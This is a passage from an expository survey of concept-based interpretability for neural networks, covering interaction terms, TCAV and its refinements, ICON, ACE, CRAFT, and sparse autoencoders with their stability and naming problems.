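The length of the list depends on which terms are available. The table shows how many terms, not counting a constant, it takes to describe three simple behaviours of a model with three features.

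| The model outputs 1 if | AND terms only | AND and OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three features are present | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| any of them is present | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| an odd number of them is present | 7 | 5 | 1 |

With AND terms only, "any of three" becomes three single effects of +1, three pair effects of −1 and a triple effect of +1, but it would be odd to say that a model with this behaviour has learned seven concepts. Li and Zhang introduced OR terms to get sparser results. This is reasonable if the aim is a short description, but it weakens the conclusion that the terms are the network's own symbols. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this, writing that AND-OR interactions are not the only possible representation and that their model is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

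A good fit is also easier to reach with only ten features. On reviews of 8 to 15 words, Kang and colleagues got an *R*² of 0.84 with single words alone and 0.96 once they added pairs. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, the roughly 80 terms that SPEX found gave 0.71, and on DROP its sparse formulas never exceeded 0.67. SPEX may have missed some important terms, so interactions in long texts could still be sparse, but we can infer little about a full page of text from the value of 0.997 for ten features. The 79 salient effects are few compared with 2,000, but they are still many for a person who wants to understand a sentence of ten phrases.

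The researchers also chose the features, selecting meaningful phrases by hand for the language models. For the image networks, they divided an early layer into 25 blocks, used the ten with the highest average activation, and never masked the other 15. The interactions therefore describe how the network's output depends on ten strongly active regions while the rest of the image stays visible.

### Do the same interactions appear elsewhere?

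The group's best answer to the objection that interactions are a mathematical artefact is transfer, meaning that the same interactions reappear across inputs. An artefact of one input would be unlikely to reappear in another. Li and Zhang tested this on smaller networks for tables, images and shapes. A list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones in a category, and an interaction tended to push the output in the same direction each time it appeared.

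They included cases where the tests should fail. When they trained networks on data with wrong labels or heavy noise, the interactions transferred less and became less consistent in direction, although they still summed exactly to the output. In another experiment, they coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red. The networks could then rely on colour alone, and interactions between image regions became weak. These controls strengthen the case because they show that the measures respond to what a network has learned.

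The comparison between networks is less convincing. Li and Zhang found that two networks trained for the same task shared 50% to 95% of their salient interactions, depending on how large an effect had to be to count, while random sets overlapped by less than 5%. But most random sets contain many features, and the effects that networks share may mostly involve one or two. Any two accurate models would probably react to the same important word. A fairer baseline would draw random sets of the same sizes as the salient interactions. In the 2026 comparison of language models, single features and pairs were the most widely shared, and the researchers had chosen a predicted word that both models ranked first.

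Zhang and colleagues add that interactions transfer between models whereas individual neurons do not, and suggest that interactions may be more fundamental. The comparison is uneven because two models that read the same sentence share the same words, which makes their interactions easy to match, while neuron 50 in one network has no natural counterpart in another.

Another experiment links interactions to how well a network generalises. The researchers trained two copies of VGG-16 on separate halves of an image collection and checked which interactions appeared in both. More than 70% of single-feature effects did, but only about a third of six-feature effects. During training, simple interactions strengthened first, and more complex ones grew later, as the network began to overfit its training images. This suggests that interaction scores capture something useful about learning, although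 the experiment covers one type of network.

None of these tests measures whether people would recognise the combinations as concepts. Ren and colleagues explicitly set aside such "cognitive issues" and describe what they study more precisely as "sparse primitive inference patterns". Zhang and colleagues compare interactions in language to phrases the network has learned, but say that these phrases may differ from human intuition. On this reading, the claim is that a short list of AND and OR terms predicts the network's behaviour, which is much weaker than saying that the network has concepts like ours.

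The results for faces seem closer to ordinary concepts, but people had chosen the parts beforehand, as they had for the formula "mouth AND NOT eyes". With square patches, the top left patch might show hair in one photograph and a wall in the next, so the same pair of patches would not have a consistent meaning across photographs. Zhang and colleagues could look for the same interaction in 50 faces only because someone had already marked the left eye in each.

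## Concepts supplied by people

A zebra's stripes cover different pixels in different photographs, because the animal may stand on the left of one and on the right of the next. Stripes are an alternation between neighbouring pixels, so no single pixel is striped, and a list of those interactions would change whenever the animal moved. Some concepts have no outline, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a concept can be encoded across the whole image. An explanation in terms of stripes therefore needs a unit that stays the same while the pixels change. Researchers can look for such a unit in a network's activations, using examples that people have chosen to show what they mean by the concept.

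### What counts as a concept

*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) points out that definitions of a concept differ. The most common definition is a notion that people can describe in words, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". A survey quoted in the paper adds that the concept must be important for the model's decision. This makes it awkward to test whether stripes, for example, are important, because they would count as a concept only if they were. Other researchers call any meaningful region of an image a concept. In symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as logical statements, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, such as a head being part of a person. The interaction concepts of Zhang's group are recurring patterns that don't need names.

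Researchers also differ on what corresponds to a concept inside a network. It may be a single unit, a direction (a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer), a cluster of similar activations, or a region with a curved boundary. Some use "concept" for the direction itself, even before anyone has named it.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matches single units in an image network to concepts, using a large collection of images in which people labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. It compares the places where each unit is active with the places that people labelled, and names the unit after the concept that fits best. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that single units are significantly more interpretable than expected of an arbitrary set of directions in the same layer. However,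 a network often spreads one concept over many units, so a direction can represent concepts that a label on one unit cannot.

### TCAV step by step

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how a concept such as "striped" affects a network's prediction of a class such as "zebra". The user collects a set of pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations in one layer *l*. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The concept direction *v*, also called the concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped examples.

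The next step is to measure how the class score changes when the activations move slightly in this direction. If *f*ₗ(*x*) stands for the activations of image *x* and *h* for the rest of the network, up to the score for class *k*, the sensitivity is

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{h(f_l(x)+\epsilon v)-h(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h(f_l(x))\cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has two units, the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the zebra score for one photograph is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class *X*ₖ for which the sensitivity is positive:

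$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Any two sets of pictures produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected by chance. In their experiments, the test removed a result in which "dotted" had a high score for zebras. An average of 0.52 can pass easily if the runs vary little, so passing is evidence that an effect is consistent, but not that it is large. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores with those of directions trained only on random pictures.

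With this method, users can test concepts that are not among a network's classes. In two well-known image networks, for example, Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" for aprons. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered for dumbbells.

They also ran a test with an approximately known answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with captions of differing reliability. They then removed the captions, and if a network's accuracy stayed high, it had mainly used the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed these results. Fifty people looked at heatmaps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption was more important. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as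 when right. The comparison favours TCAV, because it started with "picture" and "caption" as separate concepts, while the participants had to work out the answer from coloured pixels. The experiment also didn't test whether people could interpret TCAV scores.

### Eight small effects and two large ones

Suppose a class has ten images, eight with a sensitivity of +0.01 and two with a sensitivity of −2. The TCAV score is 0.8, which suggests that the concept strongly supports the class. The average sensitivity is (8 × 0.01 − 2 × 2)/10 = −0.39, so on average the concept counts against the class. Kim and colleagues noted that their score uses only the sign of each sensitivity and that one could use the size instead. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines such a version, the average sensitivity over the class. The average alone would not show that most images have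 a positive sensitivity, so it is better to report both numbers.

Counting signs also makes the score unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied the effect of drawing a different set of random pictures. They proved, under mild conditions, that the variance of the concept direction falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures, and confirmed this for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as *N* grew. If an image's true sensitivity is zero, even a tiny error in the direction decides whether it counts as positive, so a more precise direction doesn't make the count more stable.

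Their remedy is to divide the random pictures into several groups, compute a score with each and average the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree, because smaller groups give noisier directions and pull the average towards 0.5. They use all the pictures for a single direction and replace the all-or-nothing count with a smooth one:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_\kappa=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

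Here *m* is the number of images and τᵢ is the uncertainty in the sensitivity for image *i* that comes from the choice of example pictures. The function Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With κ = 1, each term estimates the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A smaller κ gives the same expected score as averaging over groups and, if the errors are normally distributed, no more variance. This makes better use of the same pictures if the user can estimate the uncertainty well.

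If the uncertainty in the ten-image example is 0.1, each of the eight small sensitivities counts as 0.54 and the two large ones as 0, so the score falls from 0.8 to 0.43. But if the uncertainty is only 0.001, each of the eight counts as almost 1 and the score is 0.8 again. The new score fixes the instability but still doesn't measure the size of the effect.

### The examples define the concept

A concept direction depends on more than the random pictures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied the same explanation methods to the same network, which recognises 365 types of scene, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

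The explanations differed greatly between the two collections. A simple method that predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units. It labelled one unit a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained directions for 32 concepts on each collection. The average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the directions separated the concepts well within their own collections.

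In a layer with hundreds of units, many directions can separate the same examples, so two directions for one concept may differ partly by chance. Their low similarity does not by itself show that TCAV scores would change as much. The relabelled units are stronger evidence that the choice of examples matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few suitable collections exist.

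The choice of counter-examples also affects how well a concept can be detected. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and tried to find directions for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as counter-examples, the linear classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. With images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, they were 60 to 75% accurate. Classifiers for rulers and dark corners in the photographs were 80 to 90% accurate. A TCAV score means very little if its direction barely separates the examples from the counter-examples, so users should check the classifier's accuracy before interpreting the score.

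Even a well-separated concept can have a different measured influence in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which known properties defined each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the classifiers in both layers were over 93% accurate. The layers usually agreed. On a scale from 0, where they split evenly, to 1, where they all agree, the average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ordinary photographs.

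They also prove that directions in two layers can have the same effect for every input only if the network between them computes a very unusual function. Tests in different layers therefore measure somewhat different versions of the concept. The researchers advise testing several layers, which can reveal contradictions between the results but does not resolve them.

Position can also be part of the concept. Directions trained on pictures with stripes only on the left represented "stripes on the left". This is a problem if the user wanted stripes in general, but Nicolson and colleagues also used such directions to show that a network treated the two sides of a picture differently.

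### Concepts that are hard to detect or too many to use

An explanation that a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets suggests that the network can detect toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to predict concepts from a network's activations. They measured success by normalised average precision, which adjusts for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. Bathrooms reached 43.3%, toilets 39.9% and showers 18.8%. The gap was larger for birds, with 2.3% for their features and 65.9% for the species.

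Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class being explained. This may be too strict, because a network could combine several unreliable clues into a reliable conclusion, such as recognising a bathroom from weak signs of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub. Still, a concept that a classifier can hardly detect in the activations is a poor candidate for an explanation.

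In the same study, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They divided 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, into groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked those present in each of ten images. Software turned the ticks into scores for four classes, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring class was the network's prediction. A fourth group saw only ten example pictures per class.

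| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Network's prediction identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Longer lists took participants more time and led them to miss more concepts, but hardly changed the accuracy of their predictions. All three kinds of concept explanation were only slightly better than example pictures. Accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points between participants.

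In a second task, participants chose between explanations of different lengths after learning how often each was correct. Most (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is an upper bound, far below the hundreds of concepts or more that existing methods used. That limit is based more on what participants preferred than on what they could do, since nobody tried the first task with 64 concepts. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and developers looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

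### Concepts that share a direction

A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates its examples, which may not be the direction of the concept itself. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that unrelated signals in the activations can turn the classifier's direction away from the concept. Suppose one unit responds to stripes plus brightness and another to brightness alone. Subtracting the second unit from the first detects stripes best, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture changes only the first unit, so the true direction is (1, 0). If the gradient of the class score is (0.5, 0.8), the classifier's direction gives a sensitivity of −0.3, while the true direction gives +0.5.

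Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-based directions instead. For examples that either have the concept or lack it, the direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

$$v=\frac1{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}a_i^{\text{concept}}-\frac1{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}a_i^{\text{other}}$$

In the example, this gives the correct direction as long as both groups are equally bright on average. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the same formula because it is fast and stable, although in their experiments the different ways of computing a direction gave very similar results.

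The formula does not help if the concept examples also share something else. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. When colours and shapes were independent, the directions for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated. When only triangles could be red, the directions were slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost identical. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour did not define the class.

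Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score was misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably did not use colour. This result does not rule out colour, because every red shape in that dataset was a triangle, and a network could use red as an additional sign of a triangle without making a mistake. A picture of a red striped square would be a better test. Either way, a high score for one of two related concepts does not show which of them the network uses.

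Kim and colleagues had already suggested comparing related concepts directly. To find a direction for stripes, a user can use pictures of dotted and meshed textures as counter-examples instead of random pictures. The direction then represents what distinguishes stripes from other textures. This works for concepts that occur separately, but if "red" and "triangle" always occur together, no selection of the existing pictures can separate them.

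### Readable or used

If a classifier can detect stripes from a network's activations, the network encodes stripes, but its later layers may not use this information. TCAV is meant to test for use by measuring how the class score changes along the concept's estimated direction. However, an unused concept will still have nonzero sensitivity if its estimated direction overlaps with that of a concept the network does use.

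In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (August 2026) proposed scoring all the concepts together. Their method measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome (the correct answer for each image). Partial least squares, a statistical technique, finds a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible, then removes what these sums explain and repeats the search. Within each sum, the concept with the largest weight is credited with all the variation it can explain, and every other concept with only what it adds. For example, if sex explains 30% of the variation and income 10%, but income adds only 1% once sex is known, sex is credited with 30% and income with 1%. The shares of the concepts, the outcome and an unexplained remainder add up to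 100% in every layer, so users can compare layers.

Rane and colleagues tested this on a skin cancer network trained on images without a certain microscope artefact. They inserted the artefact into a growing share of the melanoma images in the test set. A linear classifier for the artefact attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it in the last two layers, and scores based on concept directions also stayed high. ICON attributed less than 1% to it in those layers but detected it in the early layers, where the network encoded it before filtering it out. When they trained networks on images with the artefact, its share of the importance in the output rose to 43% as it became more common among the melanomas.

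They then examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex, while linear classifiers also pointed to several health-related concepts. After retraining on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop shows that most of the network's success had depended on sex, which supports ICON's result better than a comparison of scores could.

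ICON's rule for dividing shared variation is a convention, like the rules for splitting an interaction. If a network used income but sex had the larger weight, sex would get the credit for the variation they share. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, and they advise users to confirm the results with targeted tests. Like TCAV, ICON assumes that each concept corresponds to a straight direction.

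In a network that estimates age from brain scans, age and 30 other concepts left 22% of the variation in the output unexplained. Some of this remainder may come from concepts that the network encodes in a more complicated way, and some from concepts missing from the list. ICON cannot separate the two or identify the missing concepts, and users can only add concepts they have thought of and labelled.

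## Concepts discovered inside the network

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found that players' jerseys were the most important concept for the basketball class in a widely used image network. They found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. TCAV could have confirmed that jerseys matter if a user had supplied pictures of them, but it doesn't identify which concepts to test, and a user would probably have chosen balls, hoops and courts.

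The alternative is to look for patterns that recur in a network's activations and then work out what they mean. Researchers have done this by clustering pieces of images, factorising activations and training sparse autoencoders.

### Clustering pieces of images

Automated concept-based explanation (ACE), a method from Ghorbani and colleagues, starts with a trained classifier and about 50 images of one class. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the segments can include both small textures and whole objects. Fifty images give 7,250 segments. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, records its activations in a late layer, and clusters segments with similar activations. It discards segments far from the centre of their cluster and uses each remaining cluster as a set of concept examples for TCAV. The output is a ranked list of unnamed clusters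 of image segments.

Thirty people picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. When asked to describe a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head", so people can agree that images belong together and still disagree about what they show.

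These tests measure whether the clusters make sense to people. To check whether the network uses them, Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five highest-ranked concepts from images. The network then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. They also pasted pieces of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified scattered jerseys as "basketball", for example, and in 20 of the 100 classes it recognised more than 80% of these collages. Guessing among its 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

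ACE discards segments that have few similar ones, such as a patch of grass in a single picture of a police van. This keeps the clusters consistent, but it would also remove a rare detail that causes an occasional mistake. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) add in *CRAFT* that ACE can assign each segment to only one cluster, even if it shows two things, and that the filler around a segment can influence its activations.

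### Factorising activations

CRAFT lets a piece of an image contain several concepts. It starts with all the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It takes rectangular crops of these images, which need no filler, and records their activations in a table *A* with one row per crop and one column per unit. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

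$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert A-UW^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2$$

The expression between the bars is the approximation error, and the formula sums the squares of its entries. Each column of *W* is a concept direction, and each row of *U* gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Suppose a layer has three units and the two concept directions are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). A crop with activations (4, 3, 2) contains two parts of the first concept and one part of the second. No amount can be negative, so concepts can only add to an activation and cannot cancel each other.

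If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which may split it into simpler concepts. To score the concepts, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each one by a random number between 0 and 1 and records how the network's output varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the average variation that remains when all the other concepts stay fixed, as a share of the total variation, and it includes the concept's interactions with the others. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of this index, the output fell faster than when they used TCAV scores.

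In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A heatmap showed which parts of the image influenced the classification. CRAFT also identified the two most influential concepts as "dirt" and something like "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's behaviour. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images. The table shows their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a value of 1 means the explanations did not help.

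| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Species from leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method for each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without concept maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with concept maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most in the first task, where the network had a bias for people to discover. By the last session, participants with CRAFT predicted 95.5% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT was only slightly better than the best heatmaps. In the fox task, which involved complicated errors, people did worse with concepts than with no explanation.

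The user also has to choose the number of concepts, and even with that number fixed, the factorisation generally has more than one solution. Another run can therefore return different concepts for the same network.

### Three directions in two dimensions

A language model must represent far more concepts than a single class of images contains. Its individual units are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated topics. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap.

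The smallest case has two units and three concepts. The concept directions can be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point from the centre of a triangle to its corners. A concept's measured strength is the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction, or zero if that product is negative.

| Concepts present, each with strength 2 | Activation | Readings for the three concepts |
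|---|---|---|
| first | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is active, the readings are perfect. When two are active, the right concepts appear at half their strength, and when all three are active, they cancel completely. Two units can therefore represent three concepts as long as the concepts are rarely active together.

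A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without knowing the concepts. Its input is a large collection of activations from one layer. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses autoencoders to find texts where two language models differ in performance, gives the usual two steps. For an activation *a*, they are

$$z=\max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

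The encoder turns the activation into a long list *z* of strengths, and the decoder adds up the learned directions in those proportions to rebuild the activation. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

averaged over all the activations. The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second keeps most strengths at zero, and a larger λ makes the list sparser. The directions have a fixed length, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions. A newer version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths. The output is a dictionary of learned directions, often tens of thousands of them. Researchers usually call these directions "features" or "latents", but they are not input features such as words.

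This objective rewards short, accurate descriptions of activations, but these may not match human concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two concepts always occur together, no method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Supplied concepts have the same problem, as with the red triangles.

### How a direction gets its name

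The simplest way to name a discovered direction is to look at the inputs that activate it most. For ACE and CRAFT, these are image pieces that a person can inspect. A dictionary with 32,000 directions is too large to inspect by hand, so researchers give a language model the examples for each direction and ask it for a description. They then test the description by having a language model use it to predict which new texts activate the direction.

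Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the description of each direction on 100 texts that activated it and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and guessing should give about 0.5. Only a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8. One of the best descriptions, which referred to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes", scored 0.94, while the description "punctuation marks" scored 0.49 for another direction.

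The value of a good score depends on the texts in the test. Suppose a direction is active in 1,000 texts. The 100 strongest cases are legal citations, and the other 900 are abbreviations of all kinds. A language model given only the top 20 will name the direction "legal citations". If the test also uses only the strongest cases, this name will get a perfect score, although it fits only a tenth of the texts that activate the direction. And if hardly any of the texts that do not activate the direction are about law, the vague name "legal text" will score as well as an exact one.

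Sparsity also makes the names of directions unreliable through an effect called absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe an example in which one direction represents words that start with L and another represents the word "lion". The "lion" direction can also encode the first letter, so the general direction stays inactive for "lion". Someone who relies on the general direction's name will wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the L in "lion".

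Ease of naming is also a poor guide to how well directions describe the model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of selecting activations for training. Choosing activations as different from one another as possible gave better naming scores than random selection in 79% of comparisons, but random selection gave more accurate reconstructions.

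### Two runs, two dictionaries

If an autoencoder finds the concepts that a model uses, training it again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired each direction in one autoencoder's dictionary with one in the other's, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a direction as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

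Two dictionaries of about 32,000 directions for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their directions. Two dictionaries of 131,000 directions for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in a dictionary appeared in no other run. The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. Autoencoders with the classic penalty produced more consistent directions across runs than TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies that used this older design and smaller dictionaries had found overlap above 90%.

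Some of the directions that appeared only once were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, yet the direction matched to it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. So a concept that is easy to name may not appear in a second run, and a concept missing from a dictionary may still be in the model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

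One reply is that the dictionaries differ less than the matching suggests. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small subspaces that do reappear between runs. Two people can draw different pairs of axes on a flat sheet of paper and describe every point equally well. Similarly, if activations vary within a plane, both dictionaries can capture the plane but divide it into different directions. This defends the dictionary as a whole, but it does not help a user who wants to explain a prediction with a single named direction, because a direction inside the plane is partly an accident of training.

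Other researchers have tried to make the dictionaries more stable. Paulo and Belrose report that Marks and colleagues improved TopK autoencoders by training two at once and forcing them to align. In 2025, Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed Archetypal SAE, a method for learning stable dictionaries for large vision models (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). A reliable list of concepts requires stability, but stability isn't enough, because a method could return the same arbitrary directions every time.

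Ghosh and colleagues studied whether training on more data makes dictionaries more similar. They trained four types of autoencoder on three language models and compared dictionaries from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the share of directions that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million for one type of autoencoder. Two runs on 500 million tokens would also disagree, so 29% could be closer to the achievable maximum than it seems. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that dictionaries converge with more data if, among other conditions, there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. The differences between runs suggest that at least one of these conditions often does not hold.

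### Tests with known concepts

The same dictionaries did much better on other tests. Reconstruction with 25 or 50 million tokens was nearly as good as with 500 million, and even 5 million left only a modest gap. Ghosh and colleagues also used SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. One test uses labelled examples to measure how well a single direction detects a concept. Dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens did about as well as the reference on this test, and sometimes better. Other tests switch off directions with the aim of removing a concept without damaging the model's other capabilities. Results on these tests often went up and down as the training data increased.

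An autoencoder can therefore pass many practical tests even if its dictionary shares hardly any directions with one trained on more data. Passing these tests is evidence that the dictionary contains useful information, but only weak evidence for claims about a particular direction.

Tests of this kind also start from concepts that people supplied, where autoencoders are least useful. A researcher with labelled examples can compute a concept direction from them, whereas an autoencoder has to find the concept without labels and represent it in one direction. A user who already knows the concept should therefore try the simple method first and keep the autoencoder only if it does better. Kenny Peng and colleagues gave similar advice in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Benchmarks have difficulty measuring how well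 autoencoders discover unknown concepts, because people can't label a concept they haven't thought of yet.

### From "tennis" to "tennis racket"

A dictionary of thousands of separate directions is hard to use even if every direction is named correctly. People organise concepts from general to specific, and several newer autoencoders are designed to do the same. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a hierarchy requires. "Tennis racket" should be more specific than "tennis", and an image that activates "tennis racket" should also activate "tennis", usually at least as strongly. When "tennis" is active, one of its more specific concepts should often be active too.

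One study trained six types of autoencoder on the outputs of three image networks. Five of the types had no built-in hierarchy, so the study used 500,000 images to link directions that tend to be active together. The sixth had a hierarchy built in. The links were then tested on another 500,000 images. The standard TopK autoencoder produced sensible groups, which covered about a third of its directions, but most hierarchies had only two levels. With CLIP as the image network, only a version that reconstructs each activation at several levels of sparsity went much deeper. Of its 3,341 linked directions, 1,147 were at the third level or below. The built-in hierarchy made general and specific directions active together, as intended, but most of the concepts meant to be specific were no more specific than the general ones above them.

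Absorption was the main obstacle, and the training objective helps explain why. Suppose "tennis" and "racket" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and an image contains both with strength 1. Using both directions adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single direction of length 1 halfway between them can represent the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Merging the concepts lowers the penalty, so "tennis" may stay inactive for pictures of rackets.

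Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form, in which both directions are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. They suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent levels might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

Some of the links show how the image network organises its concepts. One hierarchy divided birds into several kinds and split chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also included angels, probably because of their wings. Another grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. CLIP learned from images with captions, and the word "pool" connects these things even though they look very different. Someone who looked only at the swimming pools would have given the group a sensible name but missed its connection to the word "pool".

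The scores use image embeddings to measure how specific or similar concepts are, so they don't show whether people would find the hierarchies meaningful. The links come from one rule about which directions are active together. Changing its threshold altered the size of the hierarchies but not how the autoencoders compared, though a different rule could give a better hierarchy.

### Concepts a model can put into words

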